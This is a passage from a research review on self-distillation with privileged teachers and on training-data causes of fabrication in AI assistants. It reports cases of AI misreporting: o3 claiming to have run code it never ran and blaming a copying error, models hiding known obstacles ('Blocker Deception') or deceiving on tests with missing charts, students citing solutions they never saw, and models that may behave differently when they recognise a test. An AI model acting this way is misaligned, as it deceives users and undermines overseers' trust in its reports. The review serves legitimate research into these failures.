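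Also in 2022, Snell, Klein and Zhong described context distillation, in which the teacher has useful text in its prompt and the student learns to respond as if it had the text too. *RoDeL* (Yan, Mao and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to store documents in a model. One model writes questions about a document, and the teacher answers them with the document in view. The student then learns, through a small set of added parameters, to give the same answers without the document in its input. In its simplest form, the loss is the student's average log loss on the teacher's answers. Ordinarily the same model serves as both teacher and student, with no prior training for either role. *RoDeL* trains the teacher to write better answers and the student to make better use of them. With 270 training documents, this raised average scores by 14.6 or 20.8 points on familiar kinds of questions, depending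 on the variant, and by about 17.5 points on unfamiliar ones.

Dropping the document does little harm here because the student can memorise it. Each document gets its own extra parameters, and later questions are about that same document, so the student can answer them from memory. By contrast, a worked solution applies to only one problem, and the student will have to solve others.

### Scoring the student's own attempts

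STaR and context distillation both train the student on text that the teacher wrote. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher only scores it. The teacher is usually a larger model, but in 2026 two groups replaced it with a better-informed copy of the student. Zhao and colleagues' method, on-policy self-distillation (OPSD), shows the copy a reference solution. Hübotter and colleagues' SDPO shows it feedback, such as the error message from a failed program, or an earlier correct attempt. Robert and Qader describe the shared procedure:

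1. The student receives the problem and writes an attempt.
2. The teacher receives the problem, the solution and the student's attempt. It writes nothing, but at each position in the attempt it gives a probability to every possible next token.
3. Software compares these with the student's own probabilities at the same positions.
4. Training adjusts the student to reduce the average difference. The teacher stays fixed or follows the student slowly.

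For a problem x, a solution r and an attempt y that is L tokens long, OPSD's loss is

loss = (1/L) Σₙ KL( p_teacher(· | x, r, y₁ … yₙ₋₁) ‖ p_student(· | x, y₁ … yₙ₋₁) )

leaving out a cap on the contribution of each possible token. Other versions swap the two distributions or use a different measure of distance.

Suppose the student has just finished a calculation and gives the word "Wait" a probability of 0.30. The teacher has the solution, which shows that the calculation is right, so it gives "Wait" only 0.02. The update lowers the student's score for "Wait" in proportion to the difference, 0.28. The logarithm of the ratio, log(0.02/0.30) ≈ −2.7, measures how much the solution changes the chance of that word. According to work by Shen and colleagues, reviewed by Robert and Qader, this logarithm tends to be positive for words that the solution implies and negative for words such as "wait"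 and "maybe", because a teacher with the solution has little to reconsider.

The method is attractive because the teacher gives feedback on every token, while ordinary reinforcement learning gives a single reward for an answer of hundreds or thousands of tokens. OPSD needs one attempt of at most 1,024 tokens per problem. GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, has the model write several answers to the same problem and favours those that score above average. In the comparison that Robert and Qader cite, GRPO used eight attempts of up to 16,000 tokens each.

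### What seeing the solution does to the teacher

Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, first measured how a model's writing changes when it can see a solution. They chose 100 mathematics problems that the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B solved in one to four of eight attempts. They then counted occurrences of ten words that usually signal uncertainty: wait, hmm, perhaps, maybe, actually, alternatively, seems, might, likely and check. The last column below is calculated from their figures.

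| What the model saw besides the problem | Correct | Tokens per response | Uncertainty words | Per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 | 14.0 |
| A solution without its exploratory thinking | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 | 13.3 |
| A response written with the full solution in view | 95% | 2,808 | 24.1 | 8.6 |
| The full solution | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 | 4.7 |

The drop from 182.5 words to 8.8 comes partly from shorter responses, but the rate per 1,000 tokens also fell by two-thirds. The model's predictions also became more certain, with average entropy falling from 0.385 to 0.218.

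The ten words are a reasonable choice. Kim and colleagues had GPT-5 mark expressions of doubt in 9,600 pieces of reasoning by eight models, and the ten words covered 75% to 93% of the most common expressions, depending on the model family.

### Training on correct but overconfident reasoning

Kim and colleagues then fine-tuned one copy of the same model on 800 correct responses written without help, and another on 800 correct responses written with the full solution in view. One problem asks how many ways eight rooks can stand on a 9-by-9 chessboard, all on the same colour, without attacking one another. The unaided response contains several attempted approaches and an admission of not knowing a formula before it reaches the fact that the squares of each colour split into two independent blocks. The guided response uses this fact almost at once. Both reach 40,320, and the guided response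 contains no step that a reader could call unsupported.

The tests are sets of competition problems, the hardest of which come from the 2024 and 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME).

| Training data | AIME24 | AIME25 | AMC23 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 54.79% | 37.92% | 89.06% | 92.19% |
| 800 unaided responses | 51.04% | 40.00% | 87.66% | 90.93% |
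| 800 solution-guided responses | 20.21% | 12.71% | 57.03% | 65.52% |

A fall of more than 34 points on AIME, repeated in similar form on three other tests, is not noise, though a difference of a few points could be, since AIME has only 30 problems a year. The experiment shows that training on correct reasoning can harm a model. It doesn't show which property of the reasoning caused the harm, because the guided responses were also about a sixth as long. A model that learns to stop after 2,000 tokens has less room to find and correct a mistake, whether or not it expresses doubt.

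Kim and colleagues tested the role of doubt more directly. They trained the model with GRPO and no privileged teacher, but penalised the ten uncertainty words every time they appeared, even in correct answers. Responses became shorter and accuracy fell, as they had with self-distillation, but less steeply, possibly because the model could still express doubt in words outside the list. This is good evidence that suppressing these words can hurt a reasoning model. It doesn't separate the effect of doubt from that of length, though, since "wait" often introduces a check of earlier work, and a model that writes it less often also checks less. A cleaner test would hold the length fixed, for example by replacing doubtful passages with equally long ones that sound certain.

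### Self-distillation in mathematics and chemistry

Accuracy also fell when the student wrote its own attempts. Kim and colleagues trained four models with SDPO and full solutions. The relative drop in AIME24 accuracy was about 41% for the DeepSeek model, 12% for Qwen3-8B in thinking mode and 46% for Qwen3-1.7B. Olmo-3-7B-Instruct also ended below its starting point. GRPO raised the DeepSeek model's score slightly, from 54.7% to 56.0%. By GPT-5.4's count, which covered all expressions of doubt and not only the ten words, responses averaged 21.4 before training, 24.4 after GRPO and 9.2 after SDPO.

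One AIME problem asks for the number of ways to fill a grid of two rows and three columns with digits so that the rows, read as numbers, add up to 999 and the columns to 99. The SDPO student correctly worked out that the top row's digits must sum to 8, but it did not apply this condition and answered 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000. It checked only that the problem's sample grid fitted its solution. The GRPO student applied the condition, tried several examples and gave the correct answer, 45. Kim and colleagues picked this pair as an illustration, so it doesn't show how common such slips are.

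Simple fixes did little. A lower learning rate only delayed the decline, and letting the teacher follow the student made it worse, since the teacher grew more confident as the student did. Asking the teacher to express as much uncertainty as possible raised its count of uncertainty words from 8.8 to 31.4, far below 182.5, and the student's accuracy still fell.

Hübotter and colleagues found that SDPO beat GRPO in other subjects, including science questions, tool use and programming, with much shorter answers. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, SDPO scored 48.8% and GRPO 41.2%. Kim and colleagues attribute the difference between these subjects and mathematics to how varied the problems are. The 2,400 chemistry questions fall into six types, and the training and test questions come from the same types. The mathematics set has 14,000 varied problems, and the test problems differ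 from those used in training.

They checked this by training Qwen3-8B, with thinking switched off, on between 1 and 512 mathematics problems. On up to 128 problems, SDPO quickly reached high training scores, and its answers were up to eight times shorter. On 512, it fell behind GRPO. On AIME24 and another unfamiliar test, SDPO did worst when it had trained on the fewest problems.

These results fit the condition for closing the imitation gap. If the problems come from a few types, a student can learn to predict the solution's method from the type, and so can infer what the teacher's confidence was based on. It can't do this with a new type of problem, so it has to explore, which training has made it less likely to do.

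### How much the solution itself contributes

Some models, such as Qwen3, can either think before answering or answer directly. Zhao and colleagues' original OPSD experiments used a thinking teacher to score direct answers, so the student may have improved by learning to think rather than from the solution. Li, Xue and colleagues (2026) separated these two effects in *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models*. The table gives the average accuracy of three Qwen3 models on four sets of competition problems, tested with thinking on.

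| Student during training | Teacher | Solution shown | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original models, no extra training | none | no | 53.5% |
| Answers directly | thinks | yes | 56.2% |
| Answers directly | thinks | no | 55.4% |
| Thinks | thinks | yes | 50.7% |
| Thinks | answers directly | yes | 36.6% |

Most of the 2.7-point gain remained when the teacher saw no solution, and accuracy fell when both copies were thinking and differed only in whether they saw the solution. This suggests that the gain came mostly from the teacher's thinking, not from the solution. *Privileged Teachers Were Never About Teaching Knowledge* (2026) draws the same conclusion, calling such teachers "thinking switches" in its subtitle.

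Zhang, Chow and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?*, compared six versions of the reference for each of 5,319 problems, from the bare answer to the complete reasoning, with no reference. After 100 training steps, Qwen3-1.7B had gained 1.8 points with no reference, 1.7 with the answer to a different problem, 2.4 with either the correct answer or the complete reasoning, and 3.1 with a polished solution. The advantage of the polished solution over no reference was not significant after correcting for testing six versions. The reference did matter somewhat, because replacing the polished solution with one from another problem lowered the score by about two points.

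Zhang and colleagues then kept the same teacher and references but had the student think at length during training instead of answering directly, and the gains turned into losses. Kim and colleagues found something similar when they repeated the original setup on Qwen3-1.7B. Accuracy rose at first and later declined, but it declined from the start when the student was also thinking.

These papers agree that the most harmful combination is a student that already reasons at length and a teacher that sees the solution, but they disagree about why. Zhang and colleagues found that the teacher discouraged words of reconsideration in both setups, including the one where the student improved. When they removed or reduced the loss at those words, the student used them about as often as before, and its accuracy didn't rise. These results weaken the idea that discouraging doubt always causes damage.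 But they changed the loss only for students that answered directly, which were already improving, so the test can't rule out lost doubt as the cause of the harm to students that reason at length.

### Tasks where the student can look for itself

Agents that act in an environment seem to benefit more from a privileged teacher. *Predicting Privileged Information Effectiveness for On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Zou, Penaloza and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 kinds of privileged information on simulated household, everyday app and shop customer service tasks. Records of successful attempts usually helped more than condensed hints. Including what the environment showed at each step improved the results of models without a thinking mode on the household and app tasks. The thinking model benefited less reliably, and adding the teacher's reasoning to the record could make its results worse. Combining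 the best kind of privileged information with GRPO beat GRPO alone.

One likely reason is that an agent can recover much of the missing evidence. If the record shows that a key is in a drawer, the student can open the drawer. Robert and Qader draw the same lesson from robotics. A driving program that sees only camera images can learn from one that was given the positions of all the other cars, because the images also show where those cars are. They conclude that privileged information helps only if the student can reconstruct it when working alone.

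Zou and colleagues report each model's accuracy from its best three consecutive checkpoints, which would hide any later decline. In mathematics, accuracy often peaks early and then declines. *CEPO* (2026), which proposes another variant, reports that OPSD and SDPO finished below the untrained model on four of five tests.

### Choosing what the teacher sees

Researchers disagree about what help to give the teacher. Robert and Qader rank the bare answer as the riskiest, because the student can't reconstruct it and the teacher has nothing left to work out. They rely partly on a study by Yu and colleagues, in which a weaker model learned from a stronger one. The student scored 59.5% when the teacher saw the final answer, 63.0% when the teacher saw nothing extra, and 71.3% when the teacher saw hints for each step without the calculations. Zhang and colleagues, whose teacher was a copy of the student,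 found the bare answer about as useful as the complete reasoning. *On-Policy Self-Distillation Does Not Require Verified Privileged Information* (2026) compares correct and incorrect solutions and suggests that the help need not be correct.

Hossain and colleagues suggest that the choice of which attempts the teacher scores matters more. They cut off the student's attempts partway and had the model continue them, with and without the solution. When the original attempt had ended in a wrong answer, the model reached the correct one 77% of the time with the solution and 37% without it. When the original had ended correctly, the figures were 99% and 95%. The teacher therefore relies on its hidden information mainly when the student has gone wrong, and about 70% of the training attempts never reached a correct answer. Their remedy, OASIS, trains almost entirely on attempts that reached a correct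 answer, and shows the teacher another of the student's own attempts instead of a worked solution.

| Remedy | What it changes | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| OASIS (Hossain and colleagues) | Scores mostly correct attempts | 3.2 to 3.8 points above the original models, while OPSD's gain shrank from 3.05 points to 0.14 as model size grew |
| RLSD (*Self-Distilled RLVR*) | The reward decides whether a token becomes more or less likely, and the teacher decides only by how much | 4.69% above the original model across five tests with images |
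| *DemoPSD* | Follows the teacher less where it disagrees strongly with the student | better than GRPO and SDPO |
| AR-OPD | Shows the teacher the first half of the reasoning, then adds 60% of the further effect of the full solution | over 20% fewer shortcuts |
| Aligned critique | Shows the teacher the student's attempt with only the wrong steps rewritten | 5.27 points above OPSD with the reference solution |

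The results for the last three come from Robert and Qader's review. The remedies share an aim, which is to use the teacher where the student could plausibly have reached the same judgement. RLSD does this through a weight on each token that the student wrote. For a correct attempt, the weight is

w = p_teacher(token) / p_student(token)

and for an incorrect one it is the inverse, with limits on both. If the solution makes a token in a correct attempt 1.2 times as likely, the token gets up to 1.2 times the usual reinforcement. A "wait" that the teacher would have avoided gets less reinforcement than other tokens, but as long as the attempt succeeded, training still makes it more likely.

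No study has compared all these remedies on the same models and problems. Most of the evidence comes from models with at most 8 billion parameters, many of them from the Qwen family. Changing the random seed alone can shift AIME scores by as much as the smaller gains.

### Whether the student misreports its reasoning

The experiments show that the student becomes less accurate and expresses doubt less often. They don't establish that its written reasoning has become unfaithful, that is, a false account of how it reached its answer. A student that writes a short, confident derivation may have followed exactly those steps and got them wrong.

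Kim and colleagues' entropy measurements partly test whether the student became overconfident or only stopped writing "maybe". If it were still just as uncertain, its next-word predictions should have stayed about as spread out as before. In the DeepSeek model, the average entropy of these predictions fell from 0.378 to 0.248 after SDPO while accuracy also dropped, which looks more like overconfidence than hidden uncertainty. The evidence is limited, since the entropy of Qwen3-8B with thinking switched off hardly changed, from 0.100 to 0.099. Entropy over single words is also a poor guide to how many different solutions a model would consider. In work that Robert and Qader cite, a self-distilled model had higher entropy than one trained with GRPO but produced a narrower range of solutions.

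The clearest case of a false report is in *Self-Distilled RLVR*. A student trained with OPSD began to cite a "reference solution" that was not in its input. In one answer, it assumed nine prices because the reference solution supposedly used nine values, then doubted its own calculation because "the reference solution says 'No'". These references became more frequent throughout 100 training steps, although accuracy peaked within the first 10 to 20.

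This is the same fault as calling a heart "unchanged" in a report on a single X-ray. The teacher's prompt contained a reference solution, so the teacher could accurately mention it, but the student learned to mention one without having it. The count shows that the student misreports what it has seen, but not whether the rest of its reasoning is false.

The problem does not always grow with training. *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (2026) found that a student's answers on TauBench, a test of customer service agents, did not leak privileged information more often as training went on. A developer could filter out phrases such as "reference solution", but that would remove only the visible sign of the problem.

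Peng and colleagues show how little such filtering may achieve. They had a model write reasoning for 10,000 questions with the answer in view and measured its dependence on the answer in several ways. One is the number of distinctive words the reasoning shares with the answer. Another is how much more certain the model's predictions are with the answer than without it, averaged over the reasoning:

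dependence = average of [ H(next token | Q, reasoning so far) − H(next token | Q, A, reasoning so far) ]

Telling the model not to reveal the answer until the end made its reasoning look more like an honest derivation, since it shared fewer words with the answer, but the reasoning depended more on the answer by the second measure. Students trained on such reasoning also did worse. Having the model first write an outline without any values, such as "calculate the ratio", reduced both measures. Students trained with a refined version of this method scored up to 10 points higher than those trained on reasoning that concealed the answer.

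This is direct evidence that the teacher's reasoning can misrepresent how the teacher got its answer. The student never sees the answer, so it can't hide having used it, but it could still settle on a guess early and write steps to justify it. Researchers could test for this by changing a step in the middle of the student's reasoning and checking whether its final answer changes too. They would need to run the test before and after training with a privileged teacher, and compare the results with those of a student trained equally long without one. None of the experiments above includes this test.

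## How much of a deployed assistant's fabrication this explains

Commercial AI assistants sometimes describe a photograph that nobody attached, report the results of code they never ran, or continue a story that isn't in the conversation. Training on mismatched pairs could cause all three, but so could several other things. In the experiments on X-ray reports and truncated code, researchers changed the training data and looked at how the output changed. Researchers outside the company can't do that with a commercial assistant, so they have to infer the causes mainly from its behaviour.

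### Missing charts and broken tools

The most useful figures come from system cards, in which developers report how they trained and tested a new model. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the reasoning model gpt-5-thinking with the older o3 on tasks that lack something the model needs. One test uses CharXiv, a set of questions about charts from scientific papers, with all the charts removed. Another requires web research with a faulty browsing tool. The third consists of coding tasks with an obstacle the model can't remove, such as no network access. The fourth, AbstentionBench, measures how often a model abstains when a question has no proper answer.

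| Test | Measure | o3 | gpt-5-thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chart questions without the charts | deceptive responses | 87% | 9% |
| Web research with a broken tool | deceptive responses | 61% | 11% |
| Coding tasks with an obstacle | deceptive responses | 47% | 17% |
| AbstentionBench | unanswerable questions declined | 44% | 53% |

The improvement followed training in which OpenAI gave gpt-5-thinking tasks it couldn't complete, some made by deleting important content from users' requests, and rewarded it for admitting this. These deletions drop context deliberately, but the model was rewarded for an honest reply instead of being trained on the original target. The first three tests closely resemble the training tasks. On AbstentionBench, which covers a wider range of unanswerable questions, the gain was only nine percentage points, so a large part of what the model learned may apply only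 to the kinds of gap it was trained on.

Rewarding admissions should help whether a model learned to fabricate from mismatched pairs, from a grader that rewards guesses, or from never having seen an example with a missing chart. We therefore can't infer from the success of this training why o3 behaved as it did.

These tests also don't measure how often assistants fabricate in ordinary use. To estimate that, OpenAI used software to check both models' reasoning in a large set of conversations representative of real traffic. The software flagged deception, minor or serious, in about 4.8% of o3's responses and 2.1% of gpt-5-thinking's. On an internal set of test conversations, 81% of its flags were correct. That share could be lower in real traffic, where probably more of the responses are honest and could be flagged by mistake.

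### The code o3 never ran

In April 2025, the non-profit research group Transluce published *Investigating Truthfulness in a Pre-Release o3 Model*. The version of o3 it tested had no tool for running code but often claimed to have used one. When a user asked for a large random prime number, o3 said it had generated and checked one with a program. When the user pointed out that the number wasn't prime, o3 blamed a copying mistake. In other conversations it claimed to have used a laptop outside ChatGPT. OpenAI later confirmed that o3 sometimes made false claims about its actions and invented past experiences.

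One of Transluce's hypotheses is that dropped context contributes to o3's fabrications. Before it answers, o3 writes out reasoning that the user doesn't see, and the software discards that reasoning when the user sends another message. If the user then asks "How did you find that number?", o3 has to describe work it can no longer see. It could say so, or it could make up a plausible method.

This would become a training problem if OpenAI also trained o3 on conversations with the earlier reasoning removed and rewarded replies that explained that reasoning convincingly. Those replies would describe evidence missing from the input, as the comparisons in the X-ray reports did. Transluce couldn't check this because it had no access to the training data. The hypothesis also can't explain a false claim in o3's first reply, before the software has discarded anything.

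Human writing may be another source of fabrication. People who write online that they timed a program on their laptop usually did, but a model trained on their posts may make the same claim without having a laptop. Transluce found, however, that OpenAI's reasoning models made such claims more often than its ordinary chat models. Both kinds learn from human writing, so the difference suggests that something in the training of reasoning models makes these false claims more frequent.

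### "Keep writing the last story"

*Persona Vectors* (2025) provides the closest link between assistants' behaviour and their training data. Chen, Arditi and colleagues looked for the pattern of internal activity that distinguishes a model's invented answers from its honest ones. They scored real conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection, by how strongly each reply would push a model towards that pattern. Models fine-tuned on the highest-scoring conversations hallucinated more than those fine-tuned on a random selection.

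The researchers also had a language model remove plainly fabricated replies. The high-scoring conversations that remained often contained an underspecified request, such as "Keep writing the last story", with no story in the conversation. The assistant wrote a continuation anyway, when it should have asked which story the user meant.

These pairs are mismatched regardless of why the story is missing. The user may have written the request in a new chat by mistake, or the collection may have stored the earlier chat separately. The assistant's reply falsely implies that it knows the earlier story, but an ordinary fact-check would miss this because a made-up story contains no false claim about the world.

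The result shows that a developer can raise a model's hallucination rate by training on ordinary-looking conversations, and that requests with missing context are common among the conversations that raise it. We can't tell how much of the increase came from those requests, because the researchers selected conversations by their effect on the model, not by whether context was missing. To find out, they would have to train one model on only these requests and another on the same requests with the missing context restored.

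### Results from late 2026

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simpler version of the broken-tool test. The model gets a task that normally requires a web search, but the search tool is unavailable, and the researchers count how often the final message fails to mention this. At maximum reasoning effort, the rate was 77.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.6% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra. An earlier version of the test showed only a tenfold difference, so the size of the improvement depends heavily on the test's details.

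A reply can fail this test without containing anything made up, for example if the model answers correctly from memory but doesn't mention that it couldn't search. OpenAI also ran the test without the instructions it normally includes in its products to prevent such behaviour. For both reasons, 77.8% is not the rate at which users of GPT-5.6 Sol received invented search results. Still, GPT-5.6 Sol came after gpt-5-thinking, so OpenAI's 2025 training on broken tools hadn't solved the problem for later models.

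The trend partly reversed in November 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the two new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) discusses this kind of omission under the heading "Blocker Deception". Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions.

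Mismatched pairs explain a model's failure to report a known problem less well than they explain an invented chart. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the system card as saying that the models omitted "known obstacles". If a model receives an error message about a missing file and leaves it out of its report, the evidence was in its input.

Mowshowitz also expects such tests to become more misleading, because GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. A model that recognises a test may admit more there than it would with a user. OpenAI had checked for this earlier in a simulation of its employees' coding tasks. GPT-6 Sol, a smaller relative of GPT-6 Astra, received 36% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol. The reduction was about 37% on tasks where no model wrote anything suggesting it suspected a test. The check can't detect a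 model that suspects a test without writing so.

### Explanations that don't need mismatched pairs

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue that most tests teach models to guess. They give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a wrong answer instead costs k points, a model that is right with probability p should answer only when

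p − k(1 − p) > 0, which means p > k / (1 + k)

If wrong answers carry no penalty, even a guess with a one-in-a-hundred chance of being right is worth making, but if each wrong answer loses three points, the model should answer only when it is more than 75% sure.

OpenAI reports that its small model o4-mini answered 24% of SimpleQA questions correctly and 75% wrongly. Its successor, gpt-5-thinking-mini, answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and left about half unanswered. A developer who looked only at accuracy would prefer o4-mini, which made almost three times as many errors. The questions aren't missing any context, so mismatched pairs aren't needed to explain the difference.

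Training on unfamiliar facts may also explain some fabrication. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues found in 2024 that a model hallucinated more as it learned new facts in fine-tuning, and Bang and colleagues list this among the known causes of hallucination. The follow-up described in the first section traced much of the damage to interference between stored facts. Interference can explain why a model gives a wrong birthplace, but it doesn't obviously explain why a model describes a chart it can't see.

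A small model can also learn to give unsupported answers by training on a larger model's answers. Wee and Baghdadi (2024), in *Exploring the Knowledge Mismatch Hypothesis*, asked LLaMA models with 7 and 13 billion parameters a set of trivia questions. They made training data from each model's answers, replacing the wrong ones with "I don't know". They then fine-tuned the 7-billion model on either its own data or the larger model's. Averaged across five passes over the data, it gave 125% more wrong answers when trained on the larger model's data than when trained on its own.

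That data also contained fewer "I don't know" targets, because the larger model knew more, so the small model may have learned to answer more often. It attempted about a fifth more questions, but the share of its attempts that were wrong also rose, from 9% to 16% over the five passes combined. Some increase is expected when a model attempts harder questions. Wee and Baghdadi would have had to give both versions the same number of "I don't know" targets to isolate the effect of copying.

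OpenAI gives reinforcement learning the most weight in explaining deception. A grader that can't verify whether a model ran its tests may reward a confident claim that it did. The model can then learn to make such claims even when it expresses doubt in its reasoning. This explanation is consistent with Transluce's comparison of reasoning and chat models, and it accounts for the omitted obstacles better than mismatched pairs do.

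A related experiment suggests that models often have the information needed to admit a fabrication. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes training a model to report its own shortcuts and broken instructions. According to *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, an article about this work, a version of GPT-5 hallucinated and admitted it in 39.2% of cases across five tests, and hallucinated without admitting it in 2.9%, so it confessed to about 93% of its hallucinations. It also falsely confessed in about a fifth of the cases where it hadn't hallucinated.

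This is consistent with mismatched pairs being a cause, because a model can be uncertain about a guess and still word it as a fact. The ideal model in the earthquake example does this when it guesses the day.

Models can also get an answer wrong when they have all the evidence and know the relevant facts. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Many models recommend walking, because people usually walk short distances, even though the car has to be there. Four models got between 3.6% and 36.4% of 500 such questions wrong. These tests are better evidence than the paper's theorem on how frequent associations override a prompt, because the theorem assumes that the prompt doesn't favour either candidate, which is close to assuming the result.

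Finally, a developer whose data has no faulty pairs may still get fabrication if the data also has no examples of missing evidence, like the training sets made up only of solvable mathematics problems. Being good at reading doesn't make up for the lack of these examples. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (Roig, 2025) tested more than 30 models on questions about computer-generated business documents whose facts were known in advance. Some models that were excellent at finding facts in the documents also invented facts that weren't there.

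| Explanation | What it predicts that mismatched pairs do not |
|---|---|
| Scoring that rewards guessing | Penalising wrong answers more heavily in training reduces fabrication, even if the faulty pairs stay in the data |
| Unfamiliar facts | The same fine-tuning data harms a model that lacks the facts and spares one that knows them, although every input is complete |
| Copying a larger model | The small model's own answers do less harm, with equal numbers of "I don't know" targets |
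| Rewards for apparent success | Fabrication increases during reinforcement learning on complete inputs, mostly in claims the grader can't check |
| Strong associations | Errors favour the more common association even when the input rules it out |
| No examples of missing evidence | Fabrication occurs even if every training pair is supported |

If mismatched training pairs cause fabrication, it should be worst on the kinds of input that the pipeline damaged. The fabrications should also resemble the targets paired with those inputs, as Whisper's invented subtitle credits seem to. Restoring the missing evidence in training, with nothing else changed, should reduce fabrication.

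### What can be inferred without the data

A small number of mismatched pairs could have a large effect. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on a million conversations, and 500 of them refer to a picture that isn't there. The assistant describes the picture anyway in 400 of these and asks for it in the other 100. The best predictor for this data would describe a missing picture 80% of the time, although the mismatched pairs make up only 0.04% of the conversations. If the developer adds 3,600 conversations in which the assistant asks for the missing picture, the rate falls to about 10%.

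So o3's 87% on the missing charts could have come from a fault too rare to notice in a random sample of the data. By the same arithmetic, a modest amount of corrective training could bring the rate down to 9%. But a dataset with no missing pictures could produce the same two figures, and nothing OpenAI has published about o3 shows which explanation is right.

Developers describe their training data too generally to show whether mismatched pairs contributed to fabrication. OpenAI writes that it trained the GPT-5 models on public information from the internet, information from partners, and material from users, trainers and researchers. Its *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes the data for GPT-5.2 in much the same terms. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI mentions only "diverse datasets" and a filtering process. To judge the effect of mismatched pairs, an outsider would need to know what happens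 to a stored conversation when an attachment expires, or whether the pipeline keeps tool results with the replies that cite them.

Comparing successive models doesn't solve the problem either, because developers change many things at once. OpenAI attributes GPT-6 Astra's better alignment to work on everything from the mix of pretraining data to the grading in reinforcement learning. The fall from 77.8% to 1.6% could have come from either or both.

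The evidence that mismatched pairs cause fabrication is strongest for requests like "Keep writing the last story", where researchers found the faulty pairs in real data and showed that training on a group containing them did harm. It is weaker for the missing charts, where the behaviour is consistent with training on such pairs but nobody has found them. For claims to have run code and for omitted obstacles, the main cause is more likely to be rewards for apparent success.

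### An experiment to separate the causes

Researchers could test these explanations by fine-tuning copies of an open model on different versions of the same several thousand conversations. In each conversation, the assistant's reply would depend on a picture, a tool result or an earlier message. The replies would stay the same across versions, and only the evidence in the inputs would change.

| Version | Input | Target |
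|---|---|---|
| Complete | everything the reply depends on | original reply |
| Evidence removed | the picture, tool result or message is missing | original reply |
| Other material removed | an irrelevant part of similar length is missing | original reply |
| Corrected | the picture, tool result or message is missing | a reply that says what is missing |

The main comparison is between the first two versions. Their targets are identical, so the author, style or length of the replies can't explain a difference in results. The third version tests whether any deletion does harm. The fourth shows how much a developer gains by changing the target when the evidence has been removed.

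Removing a photograph from a training conversation can also train the model on facts it doesn't know, which is the fault that Gekhman and colleagues studied. A model that can see a photograph of a bridge can read the colour off the picture, but without the photograph it has to recall the colour or guess. To separate the two effects, researchers would need half of the conversations to concern things the model already knows, such as the colour of the Golden Gate Bridge, and half to concern private photographs. If the missing evidence is the cause, both halves should teach the model to write "in your photo" when there is no photo, whereas if unfamiliar facts are the cause, only the private photographs should.

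The researchers would then continue training each copy with reinforcement learning on complete inputs only. One grader would give zero points for both wrong answers and admissions of ignorance, and another would deduct points for wrong answers. If the copies then fabricated equally often under the same grader, the rewards would matter more than the earlier pairs. If the copy trained without evidence still fabricated more, the effect of mismatched pairs would have persisted through a stage of training that most commercial assistants undergo.

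The final tests should withhold pictures, tool results and earlier messages, including kinds of input that were never missing in training. They should also include complete inputs, to check whether the model has started ignoring evidence or refusing unnecessarily. The researchers would need about 460 test prompts per copy to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between fabrication rates of 9% and 15%. They would also need to repeat the training several times to see how much the rates vary by chance.

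Lee and colleagues compared training with and without passages, which is close to this design, but they didn't test whether the models claimed to have read something they hadn't.

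## How to audit a training pipeline for unsupported targets

Outsiders have to infer the causes of fabrication from a model's behaviour, but developers can look for mismatched pairs in their own data. The stored dataset can look sound, so an audit has to start from what the model receives:

1. Save a sample of training pairs exactly as they reach the model.
2. Record each transformation and what it removed or changed.
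3. Split each target into single claims.
4. Check each claim against the saved input.
5. Repeat the check on the untransformed pair, to separate the pipeline's faults from those already in the data.
6. Have people review some of the flagged claims and some of the accepted ones.
7. Test whether the trained model makes the same claims without the evidence.
8. Repair or discard the failing pairs, then audit again.

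### Saving the pairs

The developer needs to save each pair at the last step before the model, after the software has tokenised, packed and cut the text and cropped the images. Text tokens have to be converted back into words. The developer also needs to record which tokens count towards the loss, since those are the real target, and which earlier tokens the model can attend to, because a packed sequence can contain a definition that masking hides from the model. Random crops differ each time, so the developer needs to save several versions of each photograph.

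For the earthquake pair, the record of transformations might look like this:

| Step | Change | What it removed |
|---|---|---|
| Clean the web page | deleted menus and captions | a map caption |
| Tokenise | produced 1,310 tokens | nothing |
| Apply the length limit | kept the first 1,024 tokens | the last 286 tokens, including "on Monday morning" |
| Add the instruction | put "Summarise this article" first | nothing |

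Pretraining text needs a different check, because it has no separate target and most sentences in an ordinary document introduce facts that earlier sentences don't support. The developer can count the documents that were cut and look for later pieces that depend on something in an earlier piece, such as a variable's definition.

### Splitting targets into claims

A target often mixes supported and unsupported statements, so an audit should list its claims separately. "An earthquake struck the coast on Monday morning" contains four claims: there was an earthquake, it struck the coast, it happened on Monday, and it happened in the morning. The truncated article supports only the first two. Each claim should make sense alone and keep its qualifiers, so "may have damaged 40 homes" must not become "damaged 40 homes". The list should also include what a reply implies about its evidence, as "in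 your photo" and "I ran the tests" do.

Bergeron, Buhnila and colleagues (2025), in *HalluGuard*, distinguish claims that a document supports, contradicts or doesn't contain. They merge the last two for their classifier, but an auditor should keep them separate, because a missing detail suggests a cut or a crop, while a contradiction suggests a bad paraphrase or a mirrored image.

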